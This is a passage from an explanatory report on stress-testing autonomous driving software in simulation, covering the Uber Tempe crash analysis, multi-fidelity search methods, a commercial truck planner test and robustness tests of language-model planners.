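| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

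The sensors worked and the software detected the pedestrian early, but it made errors in classifying her, tracking her and predicting her path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane had the goal of following that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions, which would have shown the pedestrian moving steadily across the road. Even when her class briefly stayed the same, the goal was wrong. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

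Because of these errors, the software detected the emergency too late for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away and travelling at 44.8 mph. It needed about 42 m to stop within the software's braking limits (7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³). The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 m remained.

Other factors besides the perception errors contributed to the death. Uber had designed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The software was also designed not to brake hard if a collision was unavoidable. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking system was off during automated driving. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and that system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The human operator was looking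 down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed.

In Tempe, as in the failures in Perception AST and the Autoware simulation, the software had detected the object but could not make a sound prediction from its past movement. The Tempe errors occurred without rain or a sensor fault. An ordinary simulated pedestrian crossing between junctions might have exposed the problem if the test had run the real classifier and tracker. A search that only adds errors to a measured position, like the one at the crosswalk or the one that feeds position noise directly to a truck's planner, cannot change how an object is classified.

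Perception AST's thresholds could also miss this case. Delecki and colleagues chose the 15 m threshold with vehicles in mind. If software wrongly predicts that someone walking at 1.4 m/s will stand still, the error takes almost 11 seconds to reach 15 m. A test for pedestrians would need a much smaller threshold, or one that depends on whether the error puts the person inside or outside the car's path.

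After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. The company then replayed the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. It reported to the NTSB that the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That version also contained many other changes, so the replay does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the past positions.

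## How are failures carried from a simple simulator to a full one?

In the first crossing test, the network solver used at least 800,000 simulator steps per scenario. These run quickly when each step takes only a little arithmetic. A full simulator must also model the vehicle's physics, generate camera images or laser measurements, and run the driving software on them. At one second per step, 800,000 steps would take more than nine days.

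*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first uses AST to find a failure in a fast, low-fidelity simulator. A network then uses that failure as a demonstration, or an example to start from, in a slow, high-fidelity simulator.

Replaying the same disturbances in the full simulator often doesn't reproduce the failure. If the car brakes slightly harder there, it may stop half a metre short of the pedestrian it hit in the simple simulator. The replay is still useful, because a near miss is a much better starting point for a search than an ordinary crossing.

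### The backward algorithm

The network learns from the demonstration through the backward algorithm, which Koren and Kochenderfer had used in 2020 to refine failures within a single simulator. To move a failure between simulators, it works as follows:

1. The tester converts the demonstration into a form that the slow simulator accepts. If the slow simulator takes five steps for each step of the fast one, for example, each disturbance can be repeated five times.
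2. The slow simulator replays the demonstration up to a point near its end, where the network takes over.
3. The network trains from that point until it finds a failure.
4. The starting point moves back towards the beginning, and the network trains again, keeping what it has learned.
5. When the starting point reaches the beginning, the network can produce the whole failure without the demonstration.
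6. If the network repeatedly fails to find a failure, the algorithm rejects the demonstration.

Suppose the demonstration has 50 steps and the network takes over at step 46. It then chooses only five disturbances, and making the pedestrian slightly faster may be enough to close the half-metre gap. A search from the beginning would have to choose all 50, with little useful feedback before its first collision.

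Moving the start back also allows more probable failures. With Gaussian disturbances, the log-probability falls with the square of each disturbance. One acceleration of size x lowers it by x², in suitable units, while five accelerations of x/5 change the pedestrian's speed by the same amount but lower it by only 5 × (x/5)² = x²/5 in total. A network that takes over earlier can therefore replace a sudden late acceleration with several smaller ones.

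The algorithm moves on once it has found a failure, so the failure it ends with occurs in the slow simulator but may not be the most likely one there.

### Four controlled differences

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer tested the method on the pedestrian crossing, using pairs of simulators that differed in one known way. Each difference represents a shortcut developers might take to make a simulation faster.

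| Case study | Fast simulator | Slow simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | Fewer, longer steps | More, shorter steps |
| Numerical precision | Rounded positions and velocities | Full precision |
| Tracker | Off, so the car reacts to raw measurements | On |
| Laser perception | Errors added directly to the pedestrian's measured position and velocity | Simulated laser measurements that the car has to interpret |

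In all four case studies, the backward algorithm found a failure with fewer steps in the slow simulator than a direct search, which runs AST only in that simulator. But the method also needs steps in the fast simulator to produce the demonstration, and in some case studies the two stages together took more steps than the direct search.

Whether the method saves time therefore depends on how much longer a slow step takes. Let F be the number of fast steps, S the number of slow steps after the demonstration, D the number of steps in a direct search, and r the duration of a slow step divided by that of a fast one. Measured in fast steps, the two-stage search takes F + r × S and the direct search takes r × D. The two-stage search is quicker when

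r > F / (D − S).

If the two stages take fewer steps in total than the direct search, using the demonstration saves time even when r is 1. Otherwise, it saves time only if the slow simulator is sufficiently slower than the fast one.

Each case study isolates one difference between the simulators to test whether the algorithm can cope with it. Two real simulators usually differ in all these ways at once. All the case studies also use the same simple driver model, so the laser case adds a perception system but not a modern planner.

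### The DriveSim trial

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer also tried the method on DriveSim, a commercial simulator from NVIDIA. The fast stage took 265,450 steps in the simple crossing simulator. The backward algorithm then found a failure in DriveSim after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours.

The 4,060 steps in DriveSim took 36,000 seconds, an average of 8.9 seconds per step. The paper does not report a direct search in DriveSim for comparison, but one of the direct searches in the case studies took 44,800 steps. At that rate, this would take about 110 hours, or four and a half days. A direct search in DriveSim could take much longer, about 27 days if it needed as many steps as the fast stage did.

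The direct search took D = 44,800 steps, and the two stages together took six times as many. The break-even ratio is 265,450 / (44,800 − 4,060), so the two stages save time if a DriveSim step takes more than about 6.5 times as long as a step in the simple simulator. DriveSim almost certainly exceeded that ratio, because even if a step in the simple simulator took a tenth of a second, a DriveSim step would take 89 times as long.

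Other pairs of simulators are much closer in speed. In *SimFusion* (2026), by Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, a test took only about 1.8 to 4 times as long in the detailed simulator as in the simple one. With the step counts above, the two-stage method would be slower than a direct search for these pairs.

DriveSim can generate camera images and run a complete driving stack, but the trial used neither a commercial planner nor a commercial perception system. The system under test was the modified Intelligent Driver Model, with its known weakness at the curb. The trial shows that the solver can work with a slow industrial simulator and adapt a failure to it within a day. It does not show how well current driving software handles the same disturbances.

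### Searching in CARLA

The Stanford project sponsored by Allstate took a different approach and connected AST directly to CARLA, an open-source simulator with detailed sensors and physics. In an appendix to their 2021 report, Moss and colleagues describe an interface with two phases:

- In the search phase, AST adds errors to the positions and velocities that the car perceives. CARLA does not have to draw the scene or simulate any sensors, so it can run at ten times real-time speed.
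- In the sensor phase, CARLA goes back over the paths from the search and generates the sensor data that the car would have received. Software then calculates the noisy positions and velocities that result.

The next step was to fit a new disturbance model to these errors and repeat the search with it. This would help because the probabilities in an AST disturbance model are often guesses. It would also restrict the computationally intensive sensor simulation to the paths the search had explored.

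Moss and colleagues had not yet completed this loop when they wrote the report. They call the CARLA work preliminary and show a single failure, in which errors in a bicyclist's measured position and velocity cause the car to hit the bicyclist. The car used one of CARLA's basic built-in agents. The appendix gives no failure rate, log-probability or comparison with random search. They planned to test more realistic software next, such as Comma AI's OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

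The project's software later included a CARLA experiment with World on Rails, an agent that learned to drive from camera images. Julia Packages' *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment Framework* gives the code for starting 100 runs with this agent but reports no results.

The search phase avoids most of the computing time of a full simulator by leaving out slow parts such as rendering. If a DriveSim step covered 0.1 seconds of driving, as steps often did in the crossing tests, the DriveSim trial ran about 89 times slower than real time. CARLA without rendering ran ten times faster than real time. But without rendering there are no images for a detector to misread, so the search phase can only find failures that follow from the assumed errors.

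#### A camera-driven car

Sharif and Marijan (2023), in *ReMAV*, tested a car in CARLA whose neural network turns each camera image directly into steering, throttle and braking. Their method learns to score situations from recordings of the car's normal driving, and it treats a low score as a sign that the network is unsure. It then adds noise only in low-scoring situations, either to the image or to the movements of other road users.

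In a scenario with a crossing pedestrian, the rate of pedestrian collisions rose from 0.8% without disturbances to 33% when the method added image noise and 49% when it disturbed the pedestrian's movement. Adding noise at random moments raised the rate to only 6% and 13%, respectively. This suggests that the timing of the disturbances matters a great deal. However, the method does not search for the most probable failure.

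Sharif and Marijan report that their method reached its first pedestrian collision after 925 steps, compared with 4,060 in the DriveSim trial. The 4,060 steps include the training in DriveSim, but the count of 925 began only after the new method had completed up to eight hours of training. The two trials also used different cars and simulators. Sharif and Marijan acknowledge that the methods cannot be compared on equal terms.

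The paper's timing is also inconsistent. The text gives about 55 seconds for the 925 steps, but the table gives 132 seconds as the average time to the first collision. The table's 55-second figure is the time until the first disturbance of the pedestrian.

#### Full driving stacks are hard to replay

Other researchers have run searches on complete driving stacks. *DeepQTest* (2023) used reinforcement learning to test Apollo in LGSVL, a simulator with cameras, lidar and radar. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tested four systems, including Apollo and Autoware. The CARLA simulator did not support Apollo or Autoware directly, so the test required a software bridge to exchange messages with them. Each of the four systems also needed its maps in a different format.

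Timing is a more serious obstacle for AST. Apollo and Autoware schedule their own modules, and the same situation can develop differently depending on when each module runs. The backward algorithm has to return to the same moment in a demonstration many times. If the car's position differs by a metre between replays, the network trains from a different situation each time. Training from a demonstration might then fail repeatedly, and the demonstration might be rejected even though the vehicle failure it shows is real.

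Simpler systems can have this problem too. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026) tested a neural-network driver in the MetaDrive simulator, running each of 9,729 scenarios twice. Although they fixed the random seeds and restarted the simulator after every run, 1.5% of the scenarios gave a different result the second time. That is tolerable when a tester runs each scenario once, but a tester whose search replays one demonstration hundreds of times has to check that the chosen case gives the same result when rerun.

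### Failures that exist in only one simulator

A simple simulator can produce spurious failures, which do not occur in the full one. With the tracker off, for example, a single false measurement can make the car release its brakes, whereas a tracker might smooth the error out. The backward algorithm reports a failure only if one occurs in the full simulator. It eventually rejects a demonstration that does not lead to a failure there, but only after spending time on it.

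The method can miss failures that occur only in the full simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that it is biased towards failures resembling those in the fast simulator. If the fast simulator has no detector, for example, it cannot supply a demonstration in which the detector loses a pedestrian against a bright background. The network could find such a failure only by chance, while adapting another one.

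Sorokin and colleagues measured how far two levels of simulation agree. They ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, using two driving systems that also run on research vehicles:

- Autoware Mini, a compact Python version of Autoware, drove in CARLA and in a simple simulator that gave it the true positions of obstacles. It faced a crossing pedestrian or a car cutting in.
- FrenetiX, a motion planner, changed lanes on a highway in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech and in the two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad.

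In 78.5% of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX scenarios, the simulators agreed on whether the car had failed. Nearly all of this agreement was on safe runs. The car failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios, or about ten.

Sorokin and colleagues write that the simple simulator missed failures more often than it raised false alarms. Their detailed percentages imply the reverse, with roughly two false alarms per missed failure for one driving system and three for the other. They may have swapped two figures. Either way, at most about a quarter of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other.

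This small overlap is a concern for any method that starts from the simple simulator's failures, but it probably overstates how many failures the backward algorithm would lose. Sorokin and colleagues compared identical scenarios, so a collision that became a near miss counted as a disagreement. The backward algorithm can change the disturbances and turn the near miss back into a collision. Sorokin and colleagues' scenarios also came partly from a search for failures, so the percentages do not describe ordinary driving.

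### Choosing a simulator for each run

The two-stage method uses the fast simulator first and the slow one afterwards. Other methods switch between them during the search, so results from the slow simulator can also affect which scenarios the search tries next.

*Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) starts a reinforcement learning search at the lowest level of detail. The search changes level based on how many samples it has collected in situations that its learned model covers well and in those it does not yet cover well. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) instead uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next run. This version also chooses the simulator. It found failures about as well as a search restricted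 to the most detailed simulator, with much less computation.

Fidelity can mean different things in such experiments. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) uses a highway merging test whose highest fidelity level has more aggressive traffic than the lower levels, which also include sensor noise. The levels differ in how the other cars drive, not in how accurately the simulator models a given car. The test can show that an optimiser copes with misleading results from the lower levels, but not that failures carry over to a detailed simulator.

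#### Lower frame rates

Osikowicz and colleagues varied only how often the simulator updates the scene. A run at 10 frames per second takes a sixth as much computation as one at 60. They ran 1,000 scenarios at 10, 20, 30 and 60 frames per second and scored the driving from 0 to 1, with deductions for collisions and leaving the lane. In 92.5% of the scenarios, moving from one frame rate to the next changed the score by less than 0.05. These changes can add up over the three steps, so the scores at 10 and 60 frames per second could differ by almost 0.15.

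They found no obvious feature, such as a particular road shape, that marked the other 7.5%, so a tester can't simply list the situations that need a high frame rate. Their method, MFBO-Drive, predicts the score at each rate and chooses the lowest rate with a small predicted error. An ordinary version of this approach relied too heavily on low-rate runs early in the search and settled on misleading results. MFBO-Drive counters this by randomly choosing the highest rate in at least 10% of the runs.

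In 50 repeated searches, MFBO-Drive was 16.8% more efficient than the same kind of search run only at the highest frame rate. The gain came in the first half of the search. By the end, the two methods had found equally bad driving, so the runs at lower frame rates helped mainly when the search had to be short.

#### Predicting when the simulators agree

Sorokin and colleagues propose SimFusion, which predicts only whether the simple and detailed simulators will agree on a scenario's outcome, not how the car will drive. A classifier learns to predict this from scenarios run in both simulators. The search then runs each scenario in the simple simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and in the detailed one otherwise.

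The table gives the average number of failures the detailed simulator confirmed per search. A failure could be a collision, a near miss or, in the lane-change test, a car that did not reach its goal. The surrogate method replaces some detailed runs with predictions from a statistical model of the car's performance.

| | Crossing pedestrian | Car cutting in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
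| Time per search | 3 hours | 2.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Seconds per test, simple simulator | 16 | 15 | 80 |
| Seconds per test, detailed simulator | 30 | 28 | 320 |
| Failures: simple simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Failures: detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Failures: surrogate method | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| Failures: SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

In the pedestrian scenario, the simple simulator ran the most tests, but its searches led to few confirmed failures. In the cut-in scenario, it ran almost twice as many tests as the detailed simulator, but 2.5 hours of searching with it alone led to no confirmed failures.

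SimFusion found the most failures in every scenario, but its classifier explains only part of this advantage. When Sorokin and colleagues replaced the classifier with a random choice of simulator, the search still found about 85% as many failures with Autoware Mini and 82% as many with FrenetiX. In the lane-change scenario, the random choice found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. Speed does not fully explain the advantage either, because in the cut-in scenario SimFusion found more failures than the detailed simulator alone despite completing slightly fewer tests.

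The classifier also takes time to train. Collecting the paired runs for Autoware took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as a single search. Spreading that time over six searches raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. A team that tests each new software version only once would benefit less, particularly if the new version changes where the simulators disagree.

SimFusion still misses failures that only the detailed simulator would reveal. Sorokin and colleagues reran, in the detailed simulator, a sample of scenarios that the search had generated but classed as safe because the car passed them in the simple one. The car failed in 20% of those with the crossing pedestrian and 16% of those with the lane change.

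#### What AST would need

Neither SimFusion nor MFBO-Drive accounts for how probable a scenario is. Adding the log-probability to their scores would be straightforward, but predicting how two simulators will differ would be harder for AST because its scenarios take more numbers to describe. SimFusion's classifiers used between 3 and 10 numbers per scenario, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, while a 50-step AST run at the crossing, with six disturbances per step, takes 300.

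Results from MFBO-Drive suggest that a driving score can be predicted even from hundreds of inputs. It describes each scenario with 461 numbers, mostly the positions and properties of up to 40 other vehicles. A Gaussian process, the usual model in Bayesian optimisation, had no predictive value with this many inputs. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, accounted for 83% of the variation in the driving score. That figure may be too high, because each scenario appeared in the data at four frame rates. If the random split put some of these versions in the training data and others in the test data, the forest was tested on close copies of its training cases.

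*SAVME* (2023) points out that simulators often have dozens of settings that affect fidelity, including the equations of motion, the numerical solver and the sensor models. Which settings matter depends on the system under test. A coarse sensor model may make little difference to a planner that receives exact positions, but it could hide the most important failures of a car that drives from camera images.

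## What does the method find in present-day driving systems?

Most of the searches described so far tested the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) or software not much more capable. A commercial planner fails far less often, so a solver has fewer collisions to learn from and may find none. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues reported what they call the first use of AST on a commercial planner, in a self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, an American developer of self-driving trucks, employs three of the nine authors and helped fund the research.

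### The truck and the cut-in

The truck is driving along a highway when another vehicle merges into its lane just ahead. The truck's planner samples possible paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules, and adjusts it for safety and comfort with quadratic programming, a standard way of minimising a function under constraints. The planner also has safety overrides and separate modes for departure, highway driving and arrival.

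The planner runs in Object Sim, Applied Intuition's commercial simulator. ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs, links the simulator and planner to the search algorithm. At each time step, the algorithm chooses an error and adds it to the nearest vehicle's position as reported to the planner. It doesn't change how the other vehicle drives or the planner's code.

The errors follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, whose spread grows with distance. If x is the distance to the other vehicle along the road and y the distance across it, the standard deviations are

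σₓ = 0.02x + 1 and σᵧ = 0.00625y + 0.2.

The typical sensor error along the road is 1.2 m for a vehicle 10 m ahead and 3 m for one 100 m ahead. The sideways error hardly changes with distance ahead, and is about 0.22 m for a vehicle one lane over. Warner and colleagues chose these values as upper limits for an acceptable sensor, not as measurements of a real one.

The reward is the usual one except that the penalty for a run without a collision is −α − c × d, where d is the shortest distance between the truck and another vehicle during the run. The first crossing test used the distance at the end of the run. With the shortest distance, a near miss reduces the penalty just as much even if the vehicles later move apart.

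### No collisions in 2,000 random runs

With errors drawn at random, the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. The IDM collided in 40.1% of its runs. In one batch of random runs at an intersection, the same driver model collided at a rate of only 2 in 10,000, so its collision rate depends as much on the scene and the noise as on the driver. The position errors in the truck test are large enough to make a simple driver model collide often, but the commercial planner tolerates them well.

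### How diffusion-based failure sampling works

Warner and colleagues also tested diffusion-based failure sampling, which Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues had developed on simpler problems (*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, 2024). AST looks for the single most likely failure, whereas this method tries to produce many failures, with each kind appearing in proportion to its probability under the disturbance model.

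It uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the computer takes a known sequence of sensor errors and blurs it with random static over many small steps. Step k is

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) × xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ × ε,

where ε is fresh static and βₖ is a small number that sets how much to add. After the last step, only static remains. The network learns to reverse the steps, so that it can later start from pure static and produce a new, realistic sequence of errors. It also receives a number as input, the closest approach that the sequence should cause, and a tester can therefore ask for dangerous sequences.

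At the start there are no collisions to train on, so the method works towards them in rounds:

1. It draws error sequences from the disturbance model, simulates each one, and records the closest approach.
2. It sets a threshold that the most dangerous runs fall below. In the truck test these were the closest 30%.
3. It trains the diffusion model on the recorded runs.
4. It asks the model for new sequences with closest approaches between zero and the threshold, and simulates them to see what distance they really produce.
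5. It lowers the threshold to match the most dangerous 30% of the new runs, and trains the model again on all the runs so far that lie below the current threshold.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches a collision.

Suppose the vehicles come within 4 m of each other in 30% of the first batch of sequences. The model must then produce sequences in which the closest distance is between 0 and 4 m. If the vehicles come within 2.5 m in 30% of those, the range for the next round is 0 to 2.5 m. Using a range of distances, rather than only collisions, means the model doesn't have to reproduce events that are very rare in its training data. In a small two-dimensional test, Delecki and colleagues found that giving the model the desired distance as an input cut the number of rounds from eight to four.

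### Frequent failures or likely ones

AST and diffusion sampling each had 1,000 runs for training. The trained models then produced 300 more runs for evaluation.

| | AST | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in training | 87.7% | 2.4% |
| Failure rate in evaluation | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability in evaluation | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average severity in evaluation | 165 | 115 |
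| Computing cost per collision in training | $0.012 | $0.648 |
| Computing cost per collision in evaluation | $0.023 | $0.518 |

AST made the truck crash almost every time, while diffusion sampling produced only nine collisions in its 300 evaluation runs. However, the errors that caused AST's crashes were much less probable than those that caused the diffusion collisions.

Severity is the square of the relative speed at impact. If the speeds are in metres per second, the averages correspond to about 12.8 m/s (29 mph) for AST and 10.7 m/s (24 mph) for diffusion sampling. The IDM's collisions in random runs had an average severity of 0.7, which corresponds to roughly 1 m/s. Moss and colleagues found a similar contrast in their traffic tests, where the most sophisticated of three drivers crashed least often but hardest. The comparison between the truck and the IDM is less direct than theirs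 because the truck's collisions come from a search and the IDM's from random errors.

The costs cover only renting one cloud computer at $1.20 an hour, not the simulator or anyone's working time. The difference between 2 cents and 52 cents per collision hardly matters. An engineer who has to study each collision would probably prefer nine different ones to 284 nearly identical ones.

Warner and colleagues write that both methods found failures in just 300 runs, while 2,000 random runs found none. Counting training, each method used 1,300 runs. AST also needed 4,500 preparatory runs, 300 for each of 15 combinations of settings. At the average speed of AST training, these would take about 40 hours and cost $48, more than the entire random test. The search still found failures that random testing missed, but the saving is smaller than the comparison of 300 runs with 2,000 suggests.

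Diffusion sampling may also have had too little training for a fair test. Under Delecki and colleagues' stopping rule, training with a 30% threshold continues until at least 30% of the runs in a new batch fail. The truck version went through one batch of 500 random runs and one of 500 generated runs, and 3% of its final runs failed. The original experiments used 50,000 to 100,000 runs per problem, and the failure rate was above 66% even on the hardest problems. Object Sim's limit on total simulation time ruled out training on that scale.

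### What the penalty for not crashing does

In preparatory runs, Warner and colleagues varied α, the fixed part of the penalty, and left the other settings at their defaults. The runs show how a tester can shift AST between finding failures often and finding likely ones.

| α | Failure rate under search | Average log-probability | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 | 137 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 | 126 |
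| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 | 151 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 | 152 |

The penalty determines how improbable a collision can be and still score higher than a run without one. Suppose that ordinary errors in an uneventful run add up to a log-probability of −1,500 and the truck passes the other vehicle with 2 m to spare. With c = 1,000 and α = 500, the run scores −1,500 − 500 − 2,000 = −4,000, so a collision scores higher only if the log-probability of its errors is above −4,000. With α = 10,000, the same run scores −13,500, and almost any collision scores higher, however strange the errors that cause it.

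The results vary irregularly with the settings. Raising α from 1,000 to 5,000 lowered both the failure rate and the log-probability. The default size of the solver's memory gave a log-probability of −5,360, while a smaller memory gave −3,861 and a larger one gave −3,182. Each row appears to come from a single training run, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The trend from the smallest penalty to the largest is more convincing than any step in between. The main test used α = 5,000.

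At the highest and lowest learning rates tried, which set how much the network changes after each batch, the network hardly learned to cause collisions, and its failure rate was 3%. The average log-probabilities were −1,186 and −1,886, one better and one worse than that of diffusion sampling at about the same failure rate. If these averages cover only the runs that failed, each is based on about nine collisions. Even so, part of diffusion sampling's advantage in the truck test may come from having pushed less hard towards failure, not from the diffusion model itself.

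### Why AST repeats one pattern

Maximising reward does not push a solver to find varied failures. If pushing a pendulum left or right is equally likely to make it fall, a network that always pushes left scores as well as one that alternates. Once the network has learned to push left, trying the other side lowers its reward until it has learned that too. Researchers call this lack of variety mode collapse. Soft Actor-Critic keeps some randomness in the network's choices, but in the truck test this mostly produced variations on the same collision.

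Delecki and colleagues measured the effect by running enough random simulations to collect 1,000 true failures per problem, then calculating what share of these were close to a failure each method generated. On a simulated moon landing, where the lander can drift off the pad to either side, 91% of AST's runs ended in failure, but they covered only 3% of the true failures. With diffusion sampling, 67% of runs ended in failure, and they covered 88%. Collecting the true failures for this problem took two billion random runs, or 520 days of computing on one processor core, which nobody could repeat with a commercial driving stack.

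One of the five problems was a car crossing an intersection while another vehicle turned into its lane. The search could alter the position and velocity that the car measured at each of 24 time steps, 96 numbers in all. Diffusion sampling again matched the true failures better than AST did, but an analysis of the disturbances found only one broad pattern. Some driving situations may have only one common way to fail, so a solver that finds little variety has not necessarily missed other failures.

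Diffusion models can overlook failures too. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained one model on vehicles arriving from different arms of an intersection, but it missed collisions from some arms, so they had to train a separate model for each. The separate models covered up to 80% of the true failures. The failures they missed matter little, since most involved vehicles steering abnormally after the impact.

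The claim that diffusion sampling found more varied failures is less well supported for the truck than for the earlier test problems. Warner and colleagues report no measure of variety for the truck, and nine collisions in evaluation plus 24 in training is a small sample.

### Three noise patterns

A list of several hundred numbers that made a truck crash does not tell an engineer much. Warner and colleagues looked for what the lists have in common, using principal component analysis (PCA), a method that describes each list as an average plus a few recurring patterns in different amounts. They applied it to 300 collisions from the trained AST network:

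1. Each collision becomes one row of a table D, with a column for the error at each time step.
2. PCA finds the patterns, or components, along which the rows differ most. Multiplying D by the first k of them, Vₖ, reduces each row to k numbers: D* = D × Vₖ.
3. K-means, an algorithm that sorts data into a given number of groups, divides the results into three clusters.
4. Reversing the calculation turns a typical member of each cluster back into a sequence of errors: D* × Vₖᵀ + μ, where μ is the average row.

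The three resulting sequences are called "eigenfailures". They caused collisions in every scenario tried when they were fed back into the simulator. The largest entries in the components come just before impact, so the errors mattered most then.

The sequences also show that the errors have to make the truck perceive the other vehicle too far to the left. A vehicle merging from the left then seems to still be in its own lane, so the planner does not make room for it. An engineer could make the planner more cautious when a vehicle's measured position is inconsistent with its recent movement.

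Before the leftward errors, AST also pushed the perceived position to the right, which did not contribute to the collision. The rightward errors look more like a result of unfinished training than of the solver trying to maximise its reward, which is Warner and colleagues' explanation. Under their noise model, an error of zero is always the most probable, so removing the rightward errors would have raised the reward. In the first crossing test, the network did learn to remove unnecessary sensor errors after 800,000 simulator steps.

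It is less clear how much the patterns reveal about the planner. The errors along the road varied more from one collision to the next than the sideways errors, and Warner and colleagues conclude that the errors along the road have more influence on the outcome. But for a vehicle 20 m ahead, the noise model makes errors along the road six or seven times as large as sideways ones, so they would vary more whatever the planner did. They might even vary more because the planner hardly reacts to them, which would leave the solver free to choose almost any value. Rerunning the collisions with one kind of error switched off would show which explanation is right.

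K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, so the collisions may not fall naturally into three groups. All 300 collisions came from one trained network, so the clusters are probably three versions of one strategy rather than three separate weaknesses. The first three components account for only 40% of the variation, but the simplified sequences still cause collisions, which suggests that much of the remaining 60% was not needed to cause them.

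### Four unavoidable collisions and five planner failures

Warner and colleagues sorted the nine collisions from diffusion sampling by the braking that would have prevented them. For two vehicles in line, the required deceleration is usually

(closing speed)² / (2 × gap).

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the truck must brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a collision if the gap is 10 m, and at 10 m/s² if the gap is 5 m. It can brake at no more than 7 m/s². Four collisions required braking above that limit and were classed as unavoidable. In the other five, the truck could have stopped within the limit, so these were classed as planner failures. In ten further runs, the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of a collision but did not touch.

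Like the other physical tests of avoidability, this one depends on when it is applied. The required braking rises without limit as the gap shrinks, so it exceeds 7 m/s² at some point before contact in almost every straight-line collision. The result also depends on how often the gap is measured, and whether it is measured between the vehicles' bumpers or their centres. The truck may have been able to avoid some of the "unavoidable" collisions two seconds earlier. On average, the required braking passed 7 m/s² only 0.23 seconds before impact, whereas the time to collision fell below the 1.5-second warning threshold 2.24 seconds before impact.

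The other label can also be misleading. In all nine runs, the planner acted on false positions. A planner that does not brake for a vehicle reported to be in another lane may be working as designed, and the tracking, which should have caught the error, may be what needs fixing.

### What the truck test leaves open

The abstract mentions merging as well as cut-ins, but all the results come from a single cut-in scenario and two variants with different distances. The search could change only the perceived position of one vehicle, not its speed, and it could not hide that vehicle or invent another. Warner and colleagues plan to train on more scenarios, partly to keep the solver from overfitting to this one.

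The paper does not report whether Torc changed the planner in response, or whether its engineers already knew of the weakness. The planner and the simulator are both proprietary, so the test is hard for outsiders to repeat. Torc's involvement may also have affected the wording. The paper attributes the lack of collisions in random testing to the planner's "already high reliability", but 2,000 runs of one manoeuvre are weak evidence for that.

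Kodiak, another trucking company, has built its own search tool, BreakPoint, which adds realistic, time-varying errors to the signals inside its driving system in simulation. *Kodiak advances autonomous driving safety validation with two new AI tools* (Awan, 2026) reports that BreakPoint showed the perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles at industrial sites, a fault that might have taken many thousands of miles of driving to appear. Kodiak does not describe the tool as AST and has given no failure rates, so its results cannot be compared with those of the Torc test.

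### Drivers built on language models

Some researchers now use large language models as planners, giving the model a written description of the traffic and having it choose an action. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, applied AST to these planners on a simulated four-lane highway. The description lists the position, speed, acceleration and lane of the car and the five nearest vehicles. The model can change lanes to either side, speed up, slow down or make no change.

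Their search works differently from the others in this field. It freezes the traffic at one moment and changes the text that the model receives, using nine possible changes:

- two set the preferred driving style to conservative or aggressive;
- four remove the positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes;
- one removes the worked examples of earlier decisions;
- one adds random errors to the numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.2;
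- one shuffles the order of the details.

Each text must keep at least one kind of measurement, so there are 2 styles × 15 combinations of measurements × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible texts for each moment. Tree search chooses the changes one at a time. The model generates five answers to each new text, and the solver receives a reward if they are less consistent than before. If all five are the same, the inconsistency is zero. An alternative reward uses the simulator's score for the chosen actions, which falls when the car crashes.

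Neither reward includes the probability of the changes. The solver gets no larger penalty for removing every speed measurement than for adding a slight error to the numbers, so it searches for the worst text, however unlikely that text is. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for rare sensor failures.

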